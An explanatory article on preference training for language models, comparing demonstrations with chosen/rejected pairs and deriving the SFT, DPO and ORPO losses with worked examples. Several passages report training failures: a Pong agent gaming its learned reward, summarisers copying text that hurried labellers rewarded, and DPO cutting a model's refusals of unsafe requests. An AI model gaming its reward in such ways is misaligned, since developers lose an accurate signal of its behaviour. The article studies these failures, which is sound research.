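# Preference training for behaviours, output formats and language use that are hard to teach by example

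## Demonstrations, comparisons and three ways a behaviour can be hard to specify

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements that one answer is better than another. To make an AI assistant, developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then on written examples of good answers, and then on these comparisons. The comparisons help the model follow instructions, but developers also use them for behaviours that people find awkward to put into an instruction or an example, such as a tone of voice. The usual explanation is that these behaviours are hard to describe but easy to recognise. However, a behaviour can be hard to describe in at least three ways, and it can have one of these difficulties without the others.

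### From text predictor to assistant

A pretrained language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far. Given a question, it continues as its training documents might have. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without any assistant training, receives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and federal money for faith-based organisations. Nothing in its training so far has taught it to answer the question and stop.

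Lambert's *Preference Data* uses a prompt that helps show what the later stages add. It asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The prompt imitates those in IFEval, a test made of instructions that a program can check.

A demonstration is a prompt paired with the kind of answer the model should give. Here it would be the request and a poem that meets it. A person or another model can write the poem. Lambert's, which opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow", came from OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability of each token of that poem, given the request and the tokens before it. After thousands of such examples on varied prompts, the model answers requests instead of continuing them.

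A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, the better labelled "chosen" and the worse "rejected". Lambert's rejected poem begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", which breaks the rule against using the letter g. He got it by asking the same model for a goldfish poem and leaving that rule out of the request. The stored prompt still has to include the rule, or the labels would make no sense. Lambert adds that the rejected poem is also weaker as verse. The two poems therefore differ in at least two respects, and the label doesn't record which one made the chosen poem better.

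Developers can use such pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which scores answers to prompts, until it tends to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. Both methods use the difference between two answers, whereas SFT uses single answers as examples.

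Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. A further 31,000 prompts had no human labels because the reward model scored the outputs. Most of the answers the contractors ranked came from models that had already been through SFT, so they were mostly choosing between passable attempts.

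### Three kinds of difficulty

A behaviour may be hard to state as a rule, meaning that nobody can write an instruction that would let a stranger sort good answers from bad ones the way its author would. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about reward functions, which are hard to design because the user often has only an implicit understanding of the goal.

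A behaviour may be hard to write as an example. Many people can recognise a good joke but can't write one on demand.

A behaviour may also be hard to check by program, meaning that no code gives results people would accept. Where such a check exists, a developer can run it on a million answers at almost no cost and use the results directly as rewards or to label pairs of answers.

Five cases show how loosely the three go together.

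| Behaviour | State as a rule | Write as an example | Check by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON (a strict data format) | Easy: the format has a published grammar | Easy | Easy: run a parser |
| A poem in which every sentence starts with g | Easy: one line | Takes some effort, more if the verse is to be good | Easy: split the sentences and look at the first letters |
| A reply only in Korean | Easy: one line | Easy for anyone who writes Korean | Mostly easy: language detection, with doubtful cases such as brand names and code |
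| A warm tone | Hard: a reply can obey every rule of warmth and still read like a form letter | Easy for a decent writer | Hard: a classifier can only approximate it |
| A good joke | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Some of these entries are judgement calls, especially a warm tone, which looks easier or harder depending on what the examples have to show. A writer can produce one warm reply in a few minutes, but one reply doesn't show where warmth turns into gushing.

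Only the joke fails all three tests. The Korean reply passes them all, with minor exceptions such as brand names, yet developers still use preference training for it. They can say exactly what they want, commission as many examples as they can afford and detect most failures automatically. Their problem is that a model that usually replies in Korean occasionally slips into another language. Comparisons may help with this, but not because the goal is impossible to put into words.

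In *Lecture 8*, Lambert introduces preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. Later in the lecture, he builds a preference pair for a description of the ocean in all lowercase, where there is a right answer and a few lines of code supply the label. He adds that in such narrow domains, pairs of this sort can work better than pairs that someone has judged for quality. Both remarks describe practice fairly, so you can infer very little from the data format (two answers and a verdict) about why somebody chose it.

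### Backflips and cheerful prose

The method came out of robotics and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. In their best-known case, they taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. A person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and either picked the better one or answered "tie" or "can't tell". A neural network learned to predict those choices and turned them into a reward. The robot practised against that reward, and new clips went back to the person. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) puts the robot's practice over the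 same period at about 70 simulated hours. The learned reward was needed because no one could have watched all of that practice.

The authors gave the feedback for the backflip themselves. They also used 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot to move forward on one leg, and roughly 1,300 to teach a car in the racing game Enduro to keep level with the other cars instead of overtaking them.

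People can recognise a backflip from the word alone, but nobody can demonstrate one for Hopper because nobody has its body. Whether a program can define the goal is less clear than the example's reputation suggests. OpenAI calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify", but a footnote to the same post reports that the team spent two hours writing a reward by hand and that this worked too. The formula fits on a few lines and multiplies backward roll by a factor that grows with the robot's height, along with two smaller terms. The resulting flip was much less elegant. Comparisons therefore saved an hour or so and produced a nicer flip, which is a useful gain, but the example doesn't show that no program could have defined the goal.

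For most of the standard robot tasks, the paid raters applied a written rule rather than their own taste. In Hopper's ordinary running task, for example, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. Their comparisons were a way to turn a known rule into a learned reward, and the researchers could measure success because a program for the true reward already existed. This makes the standard tasks a good test of whether the method works, but they provide little evidence about goals that are hard to describe. For those, the paper's evidence is the three novel behaviours, which the researchers judged by watching.

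Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. They had the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue short excerpts from novels by a sentence or so. In one task the continuation was to be positive and happy, and in the other vividly descriptive. For each excerpt a labeller read four continuations and picked the best. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model beat the original in 88% of cases on the positive task and 86% on the descriptive one. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear further gain.

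The samples show the change more clearly than the percentages do. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The untrained model mostly continues with flat dialogue. In the trained model's continuation, the constable stands up and smiles, "obviously pleased to see them".

Both styles are easy to name, and Ziegler and colleagues gave their labellers written guidance. It told them to count physical details but not abstract facts, to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and never to choose sexually explicit text, however cheerful. They also supplied about 50 comparisons of their own, and they note that the instructions do not completely define the task. Even so, two labellers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time on the positive task, where chance would give 25%. Two of the authors agreed 62% of the time. Training still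 worked with these noisy labels, but the disagreement shows that a behaviour can be described well enough for people to start labelling and still too loosely for them to reach the same verdict.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a version of the model against a program that scores positivity, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the version trained on human choices in 77% of cases. This is decent evidence that a program built for another purpose can be a poor substitute for asking people. It doesn't rule out a better program, since a classifier trained on product reviews may not judge fiction well. The style experiments also didn't include a model trained on cheerful sentences that people had written for the purpose, so they leave open whether demonstrations would have worked as well.

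The labellers' choices also defined only part of the task. The labellers attended to style, and the researchers relied on a training penalty, which kept the model close to the original GPT-2, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, a model trained on a preference for happy text could drift into writing text that was happy but incoherent.

Summaries went less well. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons for this task, and the trained models learned to copy. In their summaries of a set of news articles, 98% of the sentences were copied whole. Labellers preferred these even to summaries written by people, but OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers disagreed. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a labeller in a hurry can approve a copied sentence quickly.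 Comparisons capture what labellers reward, which may differ from what the developer intended.

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 and the wide range of requests customers were sending it. Labellers preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. Following instructions has been the best-known use of preference training since.

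### Whose answers go into the pairs

The source of the two answers in a preference pair matters. On-policy data consists of answers sampled from the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the "policy" is the system's current way of acting and, strictly, only data from the latest version counts as on-policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for answers from the same family of models.

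The goldfish poem shows why it could matter whether the pairs come from the model being trained. Suppose the model already starts every sentence with g but rhymes badly. Pairs from another model, in which the rejected poem has sentences that don't start with g, would correct a mistake that this model doesn't make. Pairs of its own poems would include its bad rhymes alongside some better ones.

A reward model learns from answers that people have labelled, but as training changes the assistant, its answers become less like the labelled ones. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, their agent for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes this as the agent gaming its reward, because without fresh feedback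 the reward model overestimated the value of situations that no person had judged.

But the need for fresh answers varies with the task. For the two writing styles, Ziegler and colleagues found no real difference between labels gathered at the start and labels gathered throughout. For summaries, gathering labels throughout helped, and labellers preferred the resulting model roughly two times in three.

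Which training answers work better also varies with the model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several small models with DPO, either on a fixed public set of answers or on answers the models had just written, with the same automatic judge labelling both. They then measured how often each model's answers beat a set of reference answers, correcting for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 percentage points from its own answers and 3.1 from the fixed set. Zephyr-7B, which had been through SFT only, gained more from the fixed set (12.7 points) than from its own answers (5.6). Phi-2, a smaller model, got slightly worse when trained on its own answers.

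Zephyr at first gained more from the fixed set, but after one round of training on it, a second round added 12.5 points with the model's own answers and only 3 with the fixed set. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model early in preference training needs variety, which its own answers can't yet supply, and that a model further along needs quality. The models were small by current standards and were scored by a machine judge on one benchmark, so the exact crossover shouldn't carry much weight. The general idea still seems right, because if all of a model's goldfish poems are poor, choosing among them can improve it only so much.

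### What "chosen" means

"Chosen" means only that an answer was better than the other one, not that it is good. Lambert notes that every answer to a given prompt may be wrong, or every one right, and that a model can still learn from the comparison. If one goldfish poem breaks the rule in one sentence and the other breaks it in four, the first is the chosen one, even though it is not what the user asked for.

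Preference training uses comparisons partly because people are bad at giving absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, but abandoned this. Good labellers often used the scale differently, and their ratings tended to drift as the model changed and they got used to its new output. Comparisons avoid this drift because they have no scale, but for the same reason they don't show whether either answer was good.

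*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberately mediocre chosen answers. The researchers started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through SFT, and trained it with DPO on pairs whose chosen answers came from a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The official Tülu 3 recipe uses strong models to write far better ones. The model trained on the weak pairs did about as well as the one trained with the official recipe, averaging 0.4 points higher across the benchmarks. In another run, the chosen answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is worse than the Tülu model at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Tülu model's accuracy on those problems still rose by 5.5 points.

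With preference training, a model can improve by learning from answers worse than its own, as long as the rejected answers are even worse. We would not expect this from demonstrations, because the model learns to reproduce the answers it is given, including their faults. It is therefore worth reading some of the chosen answers in a preference dataset before reusing them for SFT.

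## What a comparison teaches that an example does not

Weak answers can help in pairs but not as demonstrations because preference training and SFT have different losses. The loss is the number that training reduces. At each step, a program calculates the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss would change as each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) changed. It then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The two losses have different gradients, so they move the parameters in different directions even when the same answer serves as the demonstration in SFT and the better answer in the pair.

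### The losses

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. The model, with parameters $\theta$, gives the answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The SFT loss for a demonstration $y$ is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

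The instruction-tuning loss reaches zero only if the model gives the demonstration a probability of 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that this is the same next-token loss as in pretraining, applied to instructions and their answers.

A comparison has no single target text, so developers need a model of how people choose. The usual one, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$. Write $r_w$ for the score of the winner, $y_w$, and $r_l$ for the score of the loser, $y_l$. The probability that a person picks the winner over the loser is then

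$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95% of the time. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the gap between scores matters. To train a reward model, developers adjust $r$ to make $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ small across all their pairs.

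Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives

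$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical to compute. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. Putting the model in place of the reward leaves the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l), \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big).$$

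Here $i$ stands for $w$ (the chosen answer) or $l$ (the rejected one), and $\hat r_i$ is that answer's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was at the start. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the rates of change with respect to the parameters. Training steps against this gradient, so the part in square brackets pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down. The factor in front is a weight. It is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks towards zero as the model gets the order right. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight could make the model's output degenerate.

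Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combines SFT and a comparison in one run and needs no reference model. It uses a probability averaged over the answer's $m$ tokens, $P_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/m}$, so that long answers don't look unlikely merely for being long. The odds are $P/(1-P)$. In the one-line form that *RainbowPO* (2024) gives, the loss is

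$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The left-hand term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The right-hand term falls as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected one's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

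### Three replies about a library

Suppose someone asks in Spanish when the library closes, and the model can give only three replies. Reply A is the target, "La biblioteca cierra a las seis". Reply B has a stray English word, "La library cierra a las seis". Reply C is "Está abierta hasta las seis" (it's open until six), which is just as good as A. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

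Each reply can be treated as a single option with its own logit, a raw score that the model turns into a probability. The model raises $e$ to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum over all replies. Adding $d$ to a reply's logit therefore multiplies its exponential by $e^d$ before the division.

An SFT gradient step of size one on A adds $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ to A's logit and lowers every other reply's logit by that reply's current probability, which is 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives $0.5e^{0.5} = 0.824$, $0.3e^{-0.3} = 0.222$ and $0.2e^{-0.2} = 0.164$. Dividing these by their sum, 1.210, gives new probabilities of 0.68 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.14 for C.

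For DPO, A is chosen, B is rejected and $\beta = 1$. The model starts identical to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Raising $\log \pi(A)$ would move the three logits by $(0.5, -0.3, -0.2)$, as in SFT. Raising $\log \pi(B)$ would move them by $(-0.5, 0.7, -0.2)$. Subtracting the second list from the first gives $(1, -1, 0)$, and the weight halves this to $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$. The shares become 0.824, 0.182 and 0.200. Dividing each by their sum, 1.206, gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.15 and 0.17.

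| | A: target | B: stray English word | C: good paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| One SFT step on A | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| One DPO step, A over B | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| One ORPO step, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

A gains the same amount under SFT and DPO. SFT lowers C's probability by nearly a third, although nothing is wrong with C, and DPO lowers it by about a sixth. C starts out less likely than B and stays so after SFT, but overtakes it after DPO. DPO doesn't change C's logit, so C's probability falls only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows mathematically that, in any single step, an answer that never appears in a pair gets no preference signal.

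With a small $\lambda$, ORPO behaves mostly like SFT. The comparison adds about 0.05 to A's logit and subtracts about 0.05 from B's, but the SFT term pushes C down as before.

Setting $\beta = 1$ keeps the arithmetic simple. Jurafsky and Martin give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range, and those values would make each of these steps smaller at the same learning rate. The weight changes during training. After the step above, A's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's, so the next step has a weight of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ instead of 0.5.

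A real model builds replies token by token from shared parameters instead of having a separate logit for each reply, so training on one reply also changes the probability of similar replies. B differs from A by one word, so SFT on A may well make B more likely too. Hong and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between assistant replies. The rejected answers became more likely along with the chosen ones, and sometimes overtook them.

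They blame the SFT loss, which they say does not directly penalize wrong tokens. The library example suggests a slightly different explanation. SFT did push B's logit down, but it did the same to every reply other than A, in proportion to how likely each reply already was. In a real model, training on wording that B shares with A can raise B's probability by more than this undirected push lowers it.

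### Evidence about what not to do

SFT's push against B is proportional to B's probability, which matters most when the fault is rare. Suppose the model slips into English in 1 reply in 200, so that B has a probability of 0.005. One SFT step on A then lowers B's logit by 0.005. One DPO step on the pair lowers it by 0.5, a hundred times as much, because DPO's push doesn't depend on how likely B is. This is a good reason to use comparisons against occasional faults such as slips out of Korean, though somebody still has to find or produce the bad reply for the pair.

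Goldberg (2023) uses learning theory to argue for negative feedback. A teacher who only gives correct examples can leave a learner with the wrong rule by withholding the examples that would expose it. If the learner can propose answers and be told "no", the teacher can't do this without lying. For example, Spanish speakers use the English word "software" but not "library". A demonstration containing "software" would show the model that the word is acceptable, but no single demonstration can show that "library" is not. With enough demonstrations, the absence of "library" becomes indirect evidence.

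Goldberg's argument depends on the learner getting feedback on its own guesses, so it applies to on-policy pairs but much less to a fixed dataset of responses written by other models. He gives more weight to a separate argument, about models learning to make up answers to questions they can't answer.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives some direct evidence on how much the negative half of DPO contributes. It splits the loss into a part that raises chosen answers and a part that lowers rejected ones, and tracks which part moves the model towards the desired behaviour. On data like the training set, most of that movement came from the positive part. On unfamiliar data, the negative part at first moved the model away from the desired behaviour but helped later in training. The paper suggests, cautiously, that this may be why DPO generalises better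 than SFT, in which case rejected answers matter most on prompts unlike those in the training set.

### Room for several good answers

People can say the same thing in many ways, but SFT penalises all of them except the one in the demonstration. Goldberg calls this perhaps the most intuitive argument against SFT, but he is not convinced by it, because SFT works well in practice.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If a developer adds C as a second demonstration and averages the two SFT steps, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.22 and 0.27. Neither good reply becomes less likely, but B does. SFT can therefore allow varied replies if the demonstrations are varied. But a one-sentence reply may have hundreds of good wordings, and a page of prose has far more, so the developer has to hope that the model generalises from a few.

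Comparisons treat equally good answers differently from examples. Suppose labellers compare A with C and split evenly. Half the pairs push A above C, the other half push C above A, and at the start of DPO the two cancel exactly, so the relative probabilities of A and C stay at 0.5 to 0.2. SFT on equal numbers of A and C would instead pull the two towards equal probability. A developer who only wants to remove English words would usually prefer to keep the model's existing spread of phrasings, if it is reasonable.

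This tolerance has limits, because the DPO loss for a single pair never reaches a minimum. A wider gap between A and B always lowers it a little further. If training continued on that one pair for long enough, A's logit would keep climbing until both B and C had almost no probability. Developers rely on varied pairs and short training runs to prevent this.

### Learning from a difference when neither answer is good

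*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which mediocre chosen answers improved a Tülu model, also gives the clearest demonstration that a pair can teach something its answers don't contain. It reports a controlled test with a behaviour that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer. The researchers trained it on answers with fewer headings than that, and on some with more.

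| Training | Average bold headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

Training on answers with three headings as demonstrations lowered the number of headings the model wrote, but training it to prefer those same answers over answers with two headings raised the number greatly. Pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, and pairs that preferred two headings over three cut the number to about one. These last two results show that DPO does not simply add headings whatever the data.

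The figure of 81.1 also shows a risk of preference training. The model had learned to turn nearly every word into a heading, which no reader would want. The pairs taught it to use more headings but not when to stop. Demonstrations with three headings do indicate a stopping point, even if SFT doesn't hit it exactly. For a trait such as warmth, developers also need pairs that penalise too much of it.

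A heading count is a simple quality, so the researchers also tested general ability. They took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every answer written by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They trained two Llama models on the rest and averaged their scores over eight benchmarks. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. For the 3-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0 and DPO raised it to 59.0.

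In another test, the larger model never saw a chosen answer better than its own. The researchers collected its answers to 50,000 prompts and paired each with an answer from a smaller model in the same family. Training the larger model to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on those same answers lowered the average by 1.2 points, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it by 0.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, so I would put more weight on the contrast between the three runs.

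The researchers also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. The perfect classifier can be pictured as an arrow, and two flawed teachers as arrows that point in roughly the same direction. If one teacher is more accurate, the difference between their arrows leans towards the perfect one, however poor both teachers are. The difference also contains some of the teachers' errors. With enough dimensions, those errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own, so the student improves as long as training stops before it learns too many of them. Language models are far more complicated, but the proof shows that the result is not paradoxical.

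The researchers built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. The Tülu model's gains grew with the score gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Preference training on pairs whose chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model helped more than SFT on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. That comparison is a little unfair to SFT, because the Tülu model had already been through SFT on strong answers.

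### One verdict for a whole reply

A preference label covers the whole reply, and Goldberg notes that a single score gives little information about which parts were good. The library pair shows how this affects DPO. If each word is one token, the changes to the probability of "La" cancel because both replies begin with it. At the next position, DPO raises the probability of "biblioteca" and lowers that of "library", as the developer wanted. It then raises the probability of "cierra a las seis" after "La biblioteca" and lowers it after "La library", although nothing is wrong with those words. These last two changes largely, but not exactly, offset each other because the model uses the same parameters in both contexts. If the rejected reply had used different wording throughout, DPO would have lowered the probability of all its good words along with the bad one.

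In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much text the two answers in a preference pair share. In HH-RLHF, 69 token types, mostly punctuation and words such as "the", made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared within pairs. To test whether these tokens carried any information about preference, the researchers gave an existing reward model only the frequent tokens from each answer. It agreed with the human labels 51.7% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 67.8% for complete answers and 61.4% for answers without the frequent tokens.

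One paper concludes that frequent tokens dominate and entangle DPO's gradients. Its proposed remedy keeps these tokens in the text but excludes them from the DPO score. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate from 50.4% with ordinary DPO to 53.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained about as much.

The evidence that frequent tokens dominate the gradient is less direct than that conclusion suggests. A frequent token can contribute little to the gradient, especially where its effects in the two answers cancel. Saini and colleagues found that the gradients from the chosen and rejected answers pointed in less similar directions after the frequent tokens were dropped, but this doesn't measure what share of the gradient those tokens supply. The method is also sensitive to how many token types are dropped. Dropping about 50 helped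 Llama, but dropping about 25 (48.2%) or 100 (42.7%) left it worse than ordinary DPO. The dropped types include the asterisks that mark bold text, so the method would remove much of the direct signal from pairs about layout. Other developers target particular tokens instead, for example to stop language mixing or stock phrases.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test pairs not used in training.

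The lost probability goes to other responses, which is sometimes harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on one prompt to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but variants such as lowercase "yes" gained. The result was much worse when they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained.

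A made-up example shows how this can happen. A language model gives each possible next word a score, or logit, by comparing an internal list of numbers, which represents the text so far, with a list for that word. Suppose each list has only two entries, for how negative a word is and how ordinary it is as an answer. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (1, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 2). Training on "No" over "Never" moves the internal list along the difference between the two words, (0, 1). Their shared negativity cancels, so the training pushes only towards ordinary answers. If the internal list moves by exactly (0, 1), the logit of "No" rises by 1, that of "Never" does not change and that of "Yes" rises by 2. Starting from probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", the model ends at 0.75, 0.02 and 0.24. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but both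 have become less likely and "Yes" more likely.

This creates a problem for pairs like A and B. Because they differ in one word, the label shows almost exactly what the fault is, but Razin and colleagues find, in theory and in experiments, that displacement gets worse as the model's internal representations of the two answers become more alike. Shared wording is only a rough guide to that similarity, since measures based on overlapping tokens did not identify the pairs that caused displacement. A developer would need to check the probabilities of the chosen answers during training rather than reject every pair that looks similar.

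Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Preference training also made the Tülu model worse in the delta learning experiments when the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both answers became less likely during training. The researchers suspect that DPO was making good behaviour less likely, because even the rejected answers were much better than the model's own.

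Rejected answers that the model would almost never give cause a separate problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO can move probability from nearly every answer to the one the model already favoured, which is known as the squeezing effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this effect to the downward push on rejected answers. The strong push that makes DPO useful against rare faults can therefore also do damage.

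*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this helps explain why pairs of the model's own answers often work better, since the model already gives the rejected answers a reasonable probability. For pairs from other sources, it proposes an extra stage that makes the rejected answers more likely before DPO pushes them down. With this stage, the probabilities of other answers fell more slowly in its experiments.

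## Is judging an answer easier than writing one?

Developers usually justify comparisons with a claim about people: judging an answer is easier than writing one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this a core intuition for why preference data works so well, and applies it to AI judges too. It sounds like common sense, but by itself it doesn't tell a developer to pay for comparisons instead of demonstrations. For that, four things have to be true:

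1. People can recognise a better answer than they could write.
2. Their judgements agree with one another and track the quality the developer wants.
3. The model already shows the wanted behaviour sometimes, so there is something to choose.
4. A comparison costs less than a demonstration for what it teaches.

A good novelist may write prose as well as she judges it, so a developer who has her books may not need her to judge the model's answers. Even when judging is easier, the model has to produce something worth choosing. A labeller may recognise a warm reply at once, but can't pick one if the model never writes any.

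### Summaries that beat their references

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provided early evidence that people can recognise better work than the examples they supply. The team took Reddit posts that included short summaries by the posters, ran SFT on those summaries, then ran RLHF with about 65,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained with SFT alone. They preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model about 65% of the time, even after a correction for their greater length.

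In one post, a 20-year-old asks for advice before a date at the beach. In his own summary, he calls it a first date "after 3 years in a relationship" and says he is terrified. The model's summary includes that this is his first ever date, that the pair will cycle to the beach, and that he wants tips on what to do and bring. It is more useful to someone who hasn't read the post.

However, the posters' summaries weren't a high standard to beat. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave top marks to 23% of them, compared with 45% of the larger model's. The experiment shows that training on comparisons can make a model's summaries better than the demonstrations it started from. It doesn't show that the labellers would have written worse summaries than the model, because nobody asked them to write any. On news articles, the same model only came close to the reference summaries, and labellers preferred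 the first three sentences of the article to those references. Similarly, translation models sometimes produce better translations than the references they learn from.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early open chat model, states that many team members at first favoured demonstrations because they give a "denser signal". The team then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. It stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and put more effort into comparisons, eventually collecting over 1.4 million.

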